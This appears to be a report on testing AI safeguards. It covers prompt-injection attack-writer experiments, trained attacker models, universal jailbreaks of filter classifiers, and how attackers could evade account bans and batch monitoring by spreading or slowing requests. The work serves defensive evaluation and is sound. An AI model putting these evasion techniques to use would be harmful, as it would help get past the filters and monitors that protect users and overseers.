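| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 tries |
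|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The three Flash models were about equally good at attacking, and Gemini 4 Argon was far better. Kurakin and colleagues found that its agents checked the leaderboard more often and converged on promising strategies sooner. They were also better at making the attacker's tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task.

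The three open models were very poor at resisting injections. A company that builds an agent on one of them shouldn't rely on the model alone to ignore planted instructions.

The researchers switched off the external defences around the Gemini models, so these numbers apply to the models and not to Google's products. They also ran a small test with those defences on, in which GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, an older public test. With 25 tries per scenario, it succeeded in six, and an existing open-source attack succeeded in two. Six out of 80 is much lower than the rates in the main test, but the attacker also had fewer tries and had to get the agent to do something openly malicious, so it isn't clear how much the defences helped.

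### What the free attack writers achieved

Kurakin and colleagues also had open models write attacks against the weakest and the strongest Gemini model. The table gives resistance at 150 tries, along with each open model's score on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws.

| Attack writer | Gemini 3.6 Flash resists | Gemini 4 Argon resists | Writer's ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
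| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 15% | 100% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 9% | 96.7% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 10.6% | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (closed) | 17% | 99.1% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (closed) | 3% | 87% | 87.4% |

Small differences in this comparison mean little, because the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash as an attacker are 17% and 99.1% here but 11% and 100% in the earlier comparison, with what seem to be the same settings. Figures like 96.7% also can't come from a single run of exactly 100 scenarios.

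The large differences are still informative. The free attack writers broke between 85% and 91% of the scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, so an attacker targeting that model has little reason to look for a better attack writer. Against Gemini 4 Argon, they broke between 0% and about 3%, while Gemini 4 Argon broke 13% when it attacked itself. The strongest attack writer in this test was therefore a closed model, and ordinary users couldn't have used it the same way because the researchers had switched off its safety classifiers.

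This advantage may not last. If open models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, an open model that writes attacks as well as Gemini 4 Argon could appear in the first half of 2027. But nobody has measured the lag for writing attacks, which could be longer or shorter than the lag on other tasks.

The open writers also weren't tested against Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the two targets that most clearly separated Gemini 4 Argon from the weaker writers. The results don't show how open writers would do against a target of middling difficulty, because nearly every writer beats Gemini 3.6 Flash and almost none beats Gemini 4 Argon.

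### The effect of memory and visible reasoning

Two other experiments in the study can help in setting up a test. In one, the researchers changed the attack writers' starting collection of strategies. The target was Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the table again shows its resistance at 150 tries.

| Attack writer | No strategies, nothing saved | Ready-made strategies, nothing saved | No strategies at first, successes saved |
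|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 34% | 5% |

Ready-made strategies helped the weaker attack-writing model a lot and the stronger one hardly at all. Saving each new successful strategy for use in later scenarios helped both, and it reduced the target's resistance to Gemini 4 Argon's attacks from 35% to 5%. Many tests don't carry anything over from one request to the next, but a real attacker will reuse what works, so these tests can badly underestimate the attacker.

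*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that such memories can carry over between targets. Their system learns a collection of strategies on some models and then uses it on new ones, with about ten tries per case. On AgentDojo, it succeeded in 86.7% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker could keep such a collection private and reuse it whenever a company releases a new model.

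The other experiment tested whether attackers do better when they can see the target's reasoning, the notes a model writes to itself before it answers. Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attack writer. When it could read the target's reasoning, resistance fell from 73% to 61% for Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target and from 100% to 92% for Gemini 4 Argon. For each of the two weaker targets, it fell by only two percentage points. Reasoning probably helps because it can reveal why the target rejected an attack. A company that shows users its model's full reasoning should also show it to the attack writer in tests.

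### Why these results may not apply to jailbreaks

Kurakin and colleagues call prompt injection and jailbreaks fundamentally different problems. To resist an injection, the target has to detect that an instruction comes from the wrong place, whereas with a jailbreak it has to detect that its own user's request is harmful.

The harmless goals make the difference larger. Recording somebody's heart rate breaks no rule, so it doesn't trigger a model's refusal training or a company's filters for dangerous content. The researchers chose such goals to test whether the target would follow planted instructions even when they didn't look malicious. A jailbreaker has to get past the refusal training that this test avoids, so the same attack writer might do much worse at jailbreaking.

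Harmless goals probably also make the attack writer's job easier. An open model may be willing to write an attack that makes an agent log a heart rate, even if nobody has removed the model's refusals. A program can also score the attack exactly by checking whether the agent sent the right numbers. Jailbreaks are harder to score because a judge has to decide whether, for example, a long answer about chemistry would help a criminal. If the judge is wrong, the attack writer may learn from an incorrect score.

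On the other hand, a jailbreaker controls the whole conversation, while the attacker in this test controlled only part of one tool's reply, so it is hard to say whether success rates for jailbreaks would be higher or lower. More capable attack writers probably do better at jailbreaks too, since Panfilov and colleagues found the same pattern when they studied jailbreaks.

### How a weak attack writer gives false comfort

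When Gemini 4 Argon was used to attack itself, it broke a third of the scenarios within 320 tries. It showed 100% resistance to attacks from each of Google's three Flash models. If Google had tested it only with those three, it might have concluded that the model was secure.

A small open model can become a much better attacker with training. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, gave Qwen3-4B ten tries at each of 560 prompt-injection cases. Without training, it failed every time against GPT-6-Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash. After training only against other models, it succeeded in 47.3% of the cases on GPT-6-Luna and 21.8% on Gemini 3.6 Flash.

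The training uses reinforcement learning. For each case the writer produces a group of K attacks and learns from the difference between those that worked and those that didn't. If every attack fails, it has nothing to learn from. When each attack works with probability s, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

For example, with groups of ten, a writer that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 1% chance of getting a useful group, while one that succeeds once in ten tries has a 65% chance.

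Yin and colleagues therefore trained the attack-writing model on easier targets first. It trained against GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6-Luna, and finally GPT-5.6-Terra, where it reached a success rate of 45.0% in ten tries. Without the middle stage, it reached 1.6%. Two existing methods that trained without these stages got 0%. An evaluator who had tried only those methods could have truthfully reported that even a specially trained attacker never broke GPT-5.6-Terra.

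This result also shows the limits of using the capability gap to predict danger. Qwen3-4B is much weaker than its targets, so judging the danger by its general ability would have been very misleading. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that training might break their rule, but they added that trained attackers often did badly against newer targets. Qwen3-4B, however, did fairly well against a newer target. After more training on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, it succeeded in 82.3% of cases on that model and 73.9% on the next version, which Meta had described as more resistant.

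An attacker would have to send a lot of requests to closed models to train an attack-writing model this way, and the companies that make those models might notice. But the attacker could train it against one company's model and then use it against another's, and the second company would have seen none of the training requests.

A test can also mislead if the attack writer finds only one kind of attack. Damianakis and Psounis describe a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general attack writer in 60% of scenarios at 150 tries. It resisted in only 36% when the writer was restricted to a single technique, making the attack look like a new turn in the conversation. The general writer could use that technique too, but evidently didn't explore it thoroughly.

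The underlying logic is simple. If R_c is the target's resistance to the best attacks of type c, then an attacker who can choose the type faces

lowest R_c over all types of attack

If a test omits some types of attack, the lowest value it finds can be right or too high, but never too low. Damianakis and Psounis therefore have their attack-writing model try each of 132 kinds of injection, and they report how many techniques worked as well as in how many scenarios an attack succeeded. Against Qwen3.6-35B, their system found successful attacks for more than 90% of the techniques on their list, while no rival exceeded 65%. They also used this list to write the attacks, which favors their system, though they ran extra checks for this. The trained model from Yin and colleagues still had a higher success rate at equal cost, so the system with the widest range of successful attacks doesn't always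 have the highest success rate.

### Choosing the attack writers

An evaluator should begin with several of the strongest open models available, from different makers and with their refusals removed. Benchmark scores can help narrow the choice, but it isn't clear which benchmark to use. Panfilov and colleagues found that success at jailbreaking correlated most closely with scores in subjects like psychology, perhaps because attackers need to be persuasive. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attack success is linked to skill at exploiting software, but in their own results GLM-5.3 scored far higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench and was no better at writing injections.

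It is safer to test the candidates by having them write attacks against a practice target. They should sometimes beat this target, because if they always succeed or always fail, the results can't show which writer is best. An older version of the product is often suitable. The trial also helps with interpreting the main test. If a writer regularly beats the old version but never beats the new one, that is some evidence that the new version is better. If it can't beat either version, its failure against the new one is almost no evidence of that.

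The models chosen to write attacks should then get whatever resources the claim about the safeguard allows an attacker to have. These will usually include a memory of earlier successes and a collection of known strategies. If the claim covers attackers with money and time, the models should also get training. A developer may skip the training because it is slow, but should then say that the result applies only to untrained attack writers.

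A developer with access to a stronger closed model should also use it to write attacks, with its safeguards off. Some developers already train private attack writers. The public can't use such a model today, so its results shouldn't count against a claim about attackers who have only open models. They are still useful as a warning. If the best open model breaks 3% of the scenarios and the closed one breaks 34%, the safeguard depends on open models remaining weaker than the closed one at writing attacks.

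Test reports should give results separately for each model that writes attacks, at several numbers of tries. Gemini 4 Argon's resistance to attacks it wrote itself was 87% at 150 tries and 66% at 320, so either number alone would mislead. If resistance is still falling when the test ends, the developer knows only that the test stopped before the attacker ran out of new attacks.

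## Counting what an attack costs on the live system

An attacker who has practised on a stand-in model may need only a few dozen tries on the live product. An open model that writes and revises attacks may need hundreds, and some automated searches need hundreds of thousands. The company can see all of these tries. To judge how much that visibility helps the company, an evaluator has to count tries on the live product separately from work done on the attacker's own computers.

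### Two budgets

An attacker spends only computing time on an offline attempt. When the attempt is on the live system, the company can log it, charge for it, flag it as suspicious and ban the account that sent it.

Suppose one attack takes 100,000 offline tries and 50 live ones, while another takes 50 offline tries and 100,000 live ones. The totals are the same, but an attacker could run the first from one or two accounts and would probably use up thousands on the second. If a test report gives only the total, readers can't see this difference.

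Live requests also differ in how suspicious they look. Angell and colleagues trained a stand-in model on a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. A filter that wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests would flag about 26 of these, fewer than an unskilled attacker trying jailbreaks might trigger in an afternoon. The company is more likely to notice the volume of requests than the flags. An evaluator should therefore record the number of live requests, flags and accounts used.

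Defenders have an offline budget too. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost over $1 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour. Unlike someone with an ordinary account, OpenAI can run such a search against the actual product and its filters without risking a ban.

### What 3,700 hours of public attacks found

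Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters, one that checks the user's request and one that checks the model's answer. Anthropic trained them on examples that Claude wrote from a list of allowed and forbidden content.

Anthropic first tested a prototype privately, offering up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by Anthropic's estimate, and none succeeded. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of computing power to run.

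In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration in which participants tried to get past its safeguards on eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours, or roughly 11 hours each. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline, because that participant had to supply parts of the last answer. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

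The 3,700 hours are the total for everyone, including the hundreds of people who failed, so they don't show how long one universal jailbreak takes. The winners presumably spent far less. One success also isn't enough to estimate a rate. If every hour had the same chance of success, the true average could be anything from about 660 to 146,000 hours per universal jailbreak (at 95% confidence). An attacker who finds a published jailbreak doesn't need to spend any of those hours.

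Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. It says that on a real product it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the filters, and update the filters.

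*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a later version from Anthropic that needs a fortieth of the computing of a baseline classifier and refuses 0.05% of requests in ordinary traffic. Small classifiers screen all the traffic and pass only the suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more computing. The system also uses probes, which are very simple classifiers that read the model's internal state. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got fully detailed answers to all eight questions.

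This doesn't prove that the new version is harder to break. If attackers found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, as in the public test, testers would find none in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time. The low refusal rate is the clearer improvement. It also matters for bans, because a company can punish flagged users more severely when it rarely flags honest ones.

### An attack that cost $330

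In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported an automated attack on the filters that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against biological misuse in November 2025 (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*). Their program needed to know only whether the filter had flagged each request. The attacks it found also worked on questions it hadn't used in the search, and Anthropic confirmed that the attack on its filters would have met the company's standard for a universal jailbreak.

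| Filter | Queries | Cost | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | $0.50 |
| OpenAI's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | $0.26 |

Almost anyone who seriously wanted to misuse a model could afford $330, which is about 2% of the prize Anthropic had once offered. But Davies and colleagues also spent months developing the attack, and they withheld some details to make it harder to copy. They note that Anthropic designed its filters to resist less skilled people with smaller query budgets, so the result doesn't show that the filters fail at that job. The attack would be more worrying if someone published a finished program, because others could then use it without the skill or months of work needed to develop it.

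The researchers also used accounts that were exempt from bans. Their search triggered many flags, and they expect that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned.

Money is a weak barrier because honest customers pay the same prices as attackers. To make 660,000 queries cost $330,000, a company would have to raise everyone's prices a thousandfold. But most honest customers are rarely flagged, so the company can penalize flags heavily without most customers noticing.

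The attacker also can't easily avoid flags during a live search, because the program learns by comparing requests that the filter blocks with those it lets through.

### Looking at many requests together

A filter that judges each request alone treats an account's hundred-thousandth suspicious request the same as its first. Batch-level monitoring could, for example, count how often an account is flagged, or detect two hundred new accounts that share a payment card and send nearly the same text. UK AISI recommends this kind of monitoring because defences that look at one interaction at a time have difficulty stopping the February attack.

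In the imaginary product that Clymer and colleagues describe, the company first temporarily suspends an account that keeps making suspicious requests. If the requests continue, it warns the user and then bans them. A person reviews the worst cases and may report the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to come back with a new account.

A company can also act without banning anyone. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it trained the model to be able to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says it also improved how its safeguards use context from several conversations. This should help against someone who spreads a suspicious project over several chats, but it won't necessarily connect chats from different accounts.

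### How many accounts an attacker needs

A rough estimate of the barrier is

accounts needed ≈ live queries × share flagged ÷ flags before a ban

If the filters flagged half of the 660,000 queries from the attack on Anthropic's filters, and the company banned each account after 20 flags, the attacker would need 330,000 ÷ 20 = 16,500 accounts. At $20 each, the accounts would cost $330,000, a thousand times the price of the queries. Setting them up would also take 2,750 hours if each took ten minutes.

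Now suppose the attacker practises offline and produces candidate attacks, each with a 2% chance of working on the product. On average, the attacker needs 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 live tries to find one that works. If the filters flag half of those tries, the attacker gets 25 flags and needs two accounts, which cost $40.

At a 2% success rate, an attacker needs 50 tries on average, but the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is only 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A 95% chance takes 149 tries and four accounts, which is still very little effort.

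Here is how the result changes with other assumptions, rounded up to whole accounts:

| Live queries | Share flagged | Flags before a ban | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 660,000 | 50% | 20 | 16,500 |
| 660,000 | 50% | 3 | 110,000 |
| 660,000 | 5% | 20 | 1,650 |
| 660,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 330 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 20 | 25 |
| 149 | 50% | 20 | 4 |
| 50 | 50% | 20 | 2 |
| 50 | 50% | 3 | 9 |

Even a lenient ban rule seriously hinders an attacker who needs a long search on the live system, but a strict rule does little to stop one who needs only 50 tries. A developer that relies on bans is therefore assuming that attackers can't use open models to find candidate attacks good enough to succeed within a few tries.

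Nobody has measured whether a 2% success rate is realistic for a current product with its filters on. Measured transfer rates range from below 2% for simple injections sent to leading closed models to 33% for selected texts against a small test system. At a success rate of 0.1%, the attacker would need about 1,000 tries and 25 accounts, so a product can resist transfer fairly well without making an attack expensive.

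An attack writer that works on the live product falls between the two. Google DeepMind's swarm used up to 320 tries per scenario. If a filter flagged half of those 320 tries and each account was banned after 20 flags, the attacker would lose eight accounts. Those attacks had harmless-looking goals, though, so a filter for dangerous content might flag hardly any of them.

Using a finished jailbreak also takes attempts on the live system. In their best results, Davies and colleagues allowed 50 attempts per question, so a project with 30 questions could take 1,500 more requests. The filters should flag fewer of these because the jailbreak was made to get past them, but if they flagged 5%, the attacker would still need four accounts.

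### What the calculation assumes

The figure of 50 tries depends on the candidates succeeding or failing independently. Candidates from the same open model often exploit the same weakness, so if the product lacks that weakness, they may all fail.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole collection is useless and a 50% chance that each candidate works 4% of the time. The average success rate is still 2%, but the chance of a success within 50 tries falls from 64% to about 43%, and more tries can't raise it above 50%. An attacker can reduce this risk by preparing attacks on several dissimilar models. An evaluator should therefore report results for each source of attacks, because a single average can't show whether attacks from the same source tend to fail together.

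The formula also assumes that the company bans accounts one at a time. If each ban let it find and close four of the attacker's unused accounts, the long search would need 82,500 accounts instead of 16,500, and the attacker with 50 tries would need perhaps ten. Linking an attacker's accounts is therefore most useful against attackers who need many accounts.

If the product starts refusing more requests after a few flags, an account may become useless well before the ban, and the attacker would do better to abandon it early. If the attacker abandons each account after five flags, the formula uses 5, and the 50-try attack needs five accounts.

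### False alarms

A company can't ban every user who gets a few flags, because some honest users get flagged too. Anthropic's newer filters have a 0.05% refusal rate. If all of those refusals were mistakes, someone who sends 2,000 ordinary requests in a month would get one false flag on average and would almost never reach 20.

The average understates the risk for users whose work is close to the forbidden subject. Suppose a toxicologist sends 400 requests a month and the filters wrongly flag 5% of them. She would average 20 flags a month, so a rule that bans users after 20 flags in a month would have a better than even chance of banning her in any given month.

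A stricter rule makes this worse. Suppose the company bans any new account that gets three flags in its first 40 requests. If 0.05% of ordinary users' requests are wrongly flagged, the rule would ban about one ordinary user in 800,000, but it would ban about a third of new users whose requests get flagged 5% of the time. The company could exempt people who prove that they work in a relevant field, but attackers would then have a reason to steal or fake credentials.

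When attackers are rare, even an accurate monitor can report mostly honest users. Suppose a product has 10 million users, of whom 100 are attackers. A monitor that detects 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest users would report 90 attackers and about 10,000 honest users, so fewer than 1% of the reported accounts would belong to attackers.

Monitoring can flag honest users by mistake, which is a good reason to begin with a warning or suspension and to have people review serious cases before reporting anyone. But starting gently also gives attackers more tries. When a developer reports how well its monitoring works, it should include the share of honest accounts it suspends or bans, just as it should report how often a filter refuses harmless requests. A low overall rate isn't enough if most of the mistakes affect biologists.

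### Whether attackers can stay hidden

An attacker who knows about the monitoring can try to look ordinary, for example by mixing attack requests with harmless ones. This lowers the share of the account's requests that get flagged, so it helps against a rule based on that share. It doesn't help against a rule that counts flags, because the attack requests still get the same number of them.

To lower that share from 50% to 1% in the long search, the attacker would have to send 49 harmless requests for every attack request, or 33 million requests in all. At the same price per request, that would cost $16,500. The lower share would make the account look less suspicious, but the number of requests would make it look much more suspicious, since few people send that many.

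An attacker can also slow down. Suppose a company stops counting flags after a month, and the attacker stops using each account for the rest of the month once it has 19 flags. With 1,000 accounts, the attacker could collect 19,000 flags a month without losing an account. The long search would take more than 17 months, and the company would probably change its filters before then. But an attacker who needs only 25 flags could finish in a month with two accounts. Monitoring that detects bursts of activity would miss this too.

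We have only weak evidence on how well batch-level monitoring works against such tricks. Davies and colleagues say only that the flags "may aid automated detection systems". They didn't test such a system, because their accounts were exempt from bans. Anthropic didn't investigate and block suspicious users during its public demonstration either. When British experts tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI switched off some of its protections and enforcement.

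Testers work faster with bans switched off, but their tests then can't show how many attackers the bans would have stopped. UK AISI's recommendation follows reasonably from the number of flags, but it isn't proof that the monitoring works.

A developer could test its monitoring by giving a red team ordinary accounts and asking it to run a known attack without being detected. The team should be allowed to mix in harmless requests, spread its work over time and use candidate prompts prepared on open-weight models. The developer could record how many requests the team sent before each ban, how many accounts it lost, and how many honest users the same rules would have banned over that period.

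### Expert hours as a measure

The UK AI Security Institute often reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares biological misuse tests on two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes, because the tester could use a publicly known jailbreak. Jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the tester had to develop a new jailbreak.

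The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then. The forbidden information they extracted was about as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. So the improvement was that jailbreaking took more effort, which a yes-or-no test would not have shown.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) shows how much the figure depends on what the testers attack. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. More capable models weren't much harder to break. Davies, who is also the first-named researcher on the February attack, attributes the differences mainly to how much companies invest in safeguards.

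Davies calls the time his team takes "a pretty rough metric", with good reason. The seven hours an expert spent working on one system can't be compared with the 3,700 hours of Anthropic's public test, which is the total for hundreds of people of varying skill working on another system.

Testers may also have help that attackers lack. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's systems, its experts could read the safety monitor's reasoning, study internal policies and use versions of the models without some of the guardrails. Without this access, an attacker would probably take longer. UK AISI also expects a novice to take far longer than its expert did to develop a similar attack.

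Expert hours can also fall suddenly. If someone publishes the jailbreak that took seven hours, the next person may need only minutes to copy it. Automation also reduces expert hours. The February attack took months to develop, but running the finished version takes a machine and very little human time. Judged by expert hours alone, it would look easy to repeat, but the hundreds of thousands of live queries it needs would make it very hard to repeat on ordinary accounts. Evaluators should therefore report both expert hours and live queries.

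### Adding the costs together

The UK AI Security Institute advises developers to document evidence about their safeguards, which can come from tests of the whole system or of its parts. It also suggests having third parties gather or check this evidence. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing everything at once is often impractical, so developers can test the parts separately and combine the results to estimate how much the safeguards slow an attacker down.

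Clymer and colleagues add a time penalty for each banned account. Suppose a tester needs 30 hours to get a set of forbidden answers and would have lost six accounts in the process. If replacing a banned account takes five hours, the total is 30 + 6 × 5 = 60 hours. Testers can't legally use stolen identities, so experts have to estimate how much time those would save a criminal.

The researchers then estimate how the delay changes a novice's chance of causing harm:

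chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q days without them

Here r is the number of harmful requests the novice has made, Q is the number they would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time they spend evading safeguards to get those r answers. Suppose a project needs 100 answers and the novice would ask for five a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success, so a novice who would give up after a month doesn't reach it.

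A universal jailbreak changes how the evasion time, E(r), grows with the number of requests. If every answer needs its own jailbreak, E(r) rises with each request. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker spends most of the time finding it, and the hundredth answer takes hardly longer than the second. Bans can add time to later answers, but only if the company still detects the requests after the jailbreak has got past its filters.

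Measuring the time an attack takes also doesn't capture the full effect of a ban on the attacker. A person who fears a visit from the police may stop after one warning, while a criminal using stolen accounts may not care about losing ten of them.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of argument is hard to make when someone could cause great harm with only a few requests. If a single forbidden answer is enough, a ban after 20 flags may come too late, so the filter has to block the request.

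## Choosing a response and deciding when to test again

When a test finds an attack that works, the developer should find out why it succeeded before making the filter stricter. A stricter filter usually turns away more honest users, and it may not fix the weakness that the attacker used.

| What the test found | Response | Main cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker beat the layers one at a time | Make all refusals look alike | They can't tell why the product refused |
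| One recognisable method keeps working | Train the filter on variations of it | Some new false refusals |
| The filter can't tell harmful requests from legitimate ones | Reserve the ability for verified users | Applications, delays and rejections |
| An attack writer keeps finding new methods | Train the model against a strong attacker | Possibly more refusals or less ability |
| A fooled agent can do serious damage | Limit what the agent can do | More approvals and fewer features |

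### Hiding which layer refused

McKenzie and colleagues had their best result, 71%, when they could tell which layer had blocked each attempt. They suggest having the guarded model write the refusal whenever a filter blocks a request, so that the wording doesn't reveal which layer blocked it. Response time can also reveal the layer, because a request blocked by the first filter gets a faster reply. They therefore recommend running every request through all the layers, even after one blocks it, although the developer then pays for computing that has no other use.

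The evidence of how much this helps is only indirect. Attacks prepared on a stand-in, without knowledge of the blocking layer, succeeded 33% of the time, but they differed from the 71% attack in other ways too. The $330 attack on Anthropic's classifiers would be harder to stop this way, because it relied only on whether the filter had flagged a request. Its search would probably slow down, though, if the attacker couldn't tell the filter's refusals from the model's own.

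Vague refusals also keep information from honest users. A nurse who asks about an overdose and gets a vague refusal can't tell whether the filter misread a word, in which case rephrasing would help, or whether the product never discusses the subject. The developer could let users appeal to staff who can see the reason for the refusal.

### Repairing a filter after a new attack

A developer that discovers a jailbreak can train its filter to block similar ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works when the developer has seen only one successful example of each of six jailbreak methods. They had an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, write up to 1,000 variations on each method, and trained a filter on these along with harmless requests.

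The attack success rate fell by 99.6% for the same methods and by 93.6% for altered versions of them, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher. Without the variations, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full number of variations.

Refusals of harmless requests barely rose. But the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection, which probably made the filter look better than it would on a product with different users. Peng and colleagues also chose the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep revising an attack against the repaired filter. The researchers acknowledge that someone who knows how the repair works may be able to design around it.

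Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, give some evidence from a real product of how long repairs take. They describe a repair system at Sangfor, a Chinese security company where some of them work. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples in five hours, the system checks and selects them in three, and training takes six. The total is 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs another round of training. Repairs by hand used to take 40 to 90 hours.

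Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages.

These repairs made the filter less strict in some ways. The old filter wrongly blocked 67% of harmless requests that used a role-play format attackers also use, and the repaired one blocked 1.7%. For requests about gambling, the filter caught 99% of the harmful ones, up from 43%, while false alarms fell from 18% to 1.5%. Half of the new examples are harmless, and the system keeps all the examples that the current filter gets wrong, so the filter learns that a strange format or a sensitive subject isn't enough reason to block a request.

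Repairing a filter against one kind of attack does little to stop the next kind. Ming and colleagues score each filter out of 100, with lower scores for filters that miss harmful requests or block harmless ones. On requests disguised as mathematical notation, five repairs aimed at other threats raised the score only from 58 to 69. The repair aimed at this disguise raised it to 97. An attacker who uses an open model to prepare several unrelated jailbreaks in private can therefore switch to another after each repair.

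The 16 hours also begin only when somebody notices the attack. If that takes five days, cutting the repair from 90 hours to 16 shortens the attacker's opportunity by only about a third, from 8.75 days to 5.7. An attacker who uses a jailbreak sparingly might go unnoticed for much longer.

Automatic detection can help with this. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that looks for requests unlike its training data and learns from them. In its developers' tests, it detected 96% of new jailbreaks and needed a median of two updates to block them all. But when Ming and colleagues tried it on two kinds of misinformation, it flagged none of the requests because they looked like ordinary text.

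Peng and colleagues warn that fast repair may not be enough when a single answer can cause great harm. It works better when an attacker needs many answers over a long period. A repair can also damage something that used to work, so Sangfor's system releases a new filter only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. This kind of rule is sensible, but a developer guarding against chemical weapons would want to allow a much smaller loss.

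### Reserving abilities for verified users

Sometimes the developer needs to know who is making a request, because a filter that checks the text more carefully won't help. For example, a security tester and a thief might use the same words to ask for a working attack on the same software flaw.

OpenAI moved in this direction in computer security in April 2026, when it began focusing less on what its models could do and more on who could use their most sensitive abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Ordinary users of its main models get the standard safeguards, while verified defenders can get a level of access called Daybreak Blue, with fewer refusals for defensive work. OpenAI considers each applicant's identity and intended use, the risks, and whether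 the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

This should make strict safeguards less of a burden for the people it admits. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that leading models had often been refusing many defenders' requests. But a student or the only IT worker at a small hospital may find it harder than a large security firm to show that they will strengthen cybersecurity. Someone responding to a break-in also can't wait for approval, so likely victims should apply in advance.

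Verified access also gives attackers a new target, because they can lie on an application or steal an approved account. An evaluator should treat the less restricted version as a separate product with its own claim, and have the red team try both attacks.

### Training against a private attacker

A developer can attack its own model in ways that the public can't. It can start before release, it doesn't risk account bans, and it can show the attack writer everything the model produces, including its hidden reasoning. Outsiders have that much access only to open models.

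OpenAI used its access to build GPT-Red, a model that writes attacks, mainly prompt injections. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained it against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. A round of training works like this:

1. The training system chooses a task for the defender, such as a web search, and one place where the attacker may write, such as a single search result.
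2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises the draft.
3. GPT-Red submits a final attack. It gets no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The defender does the task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the task.
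5. The system adjusts both models so that they earn more in later rounds.

The defender has to finish the task because it could otherwise resist every attack by doing nothing. The researchers used many defenders because an attacker trained against only one often settled on a narrow set of tricks. They started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing as OpenAI had used for the same stage of training its recent products.

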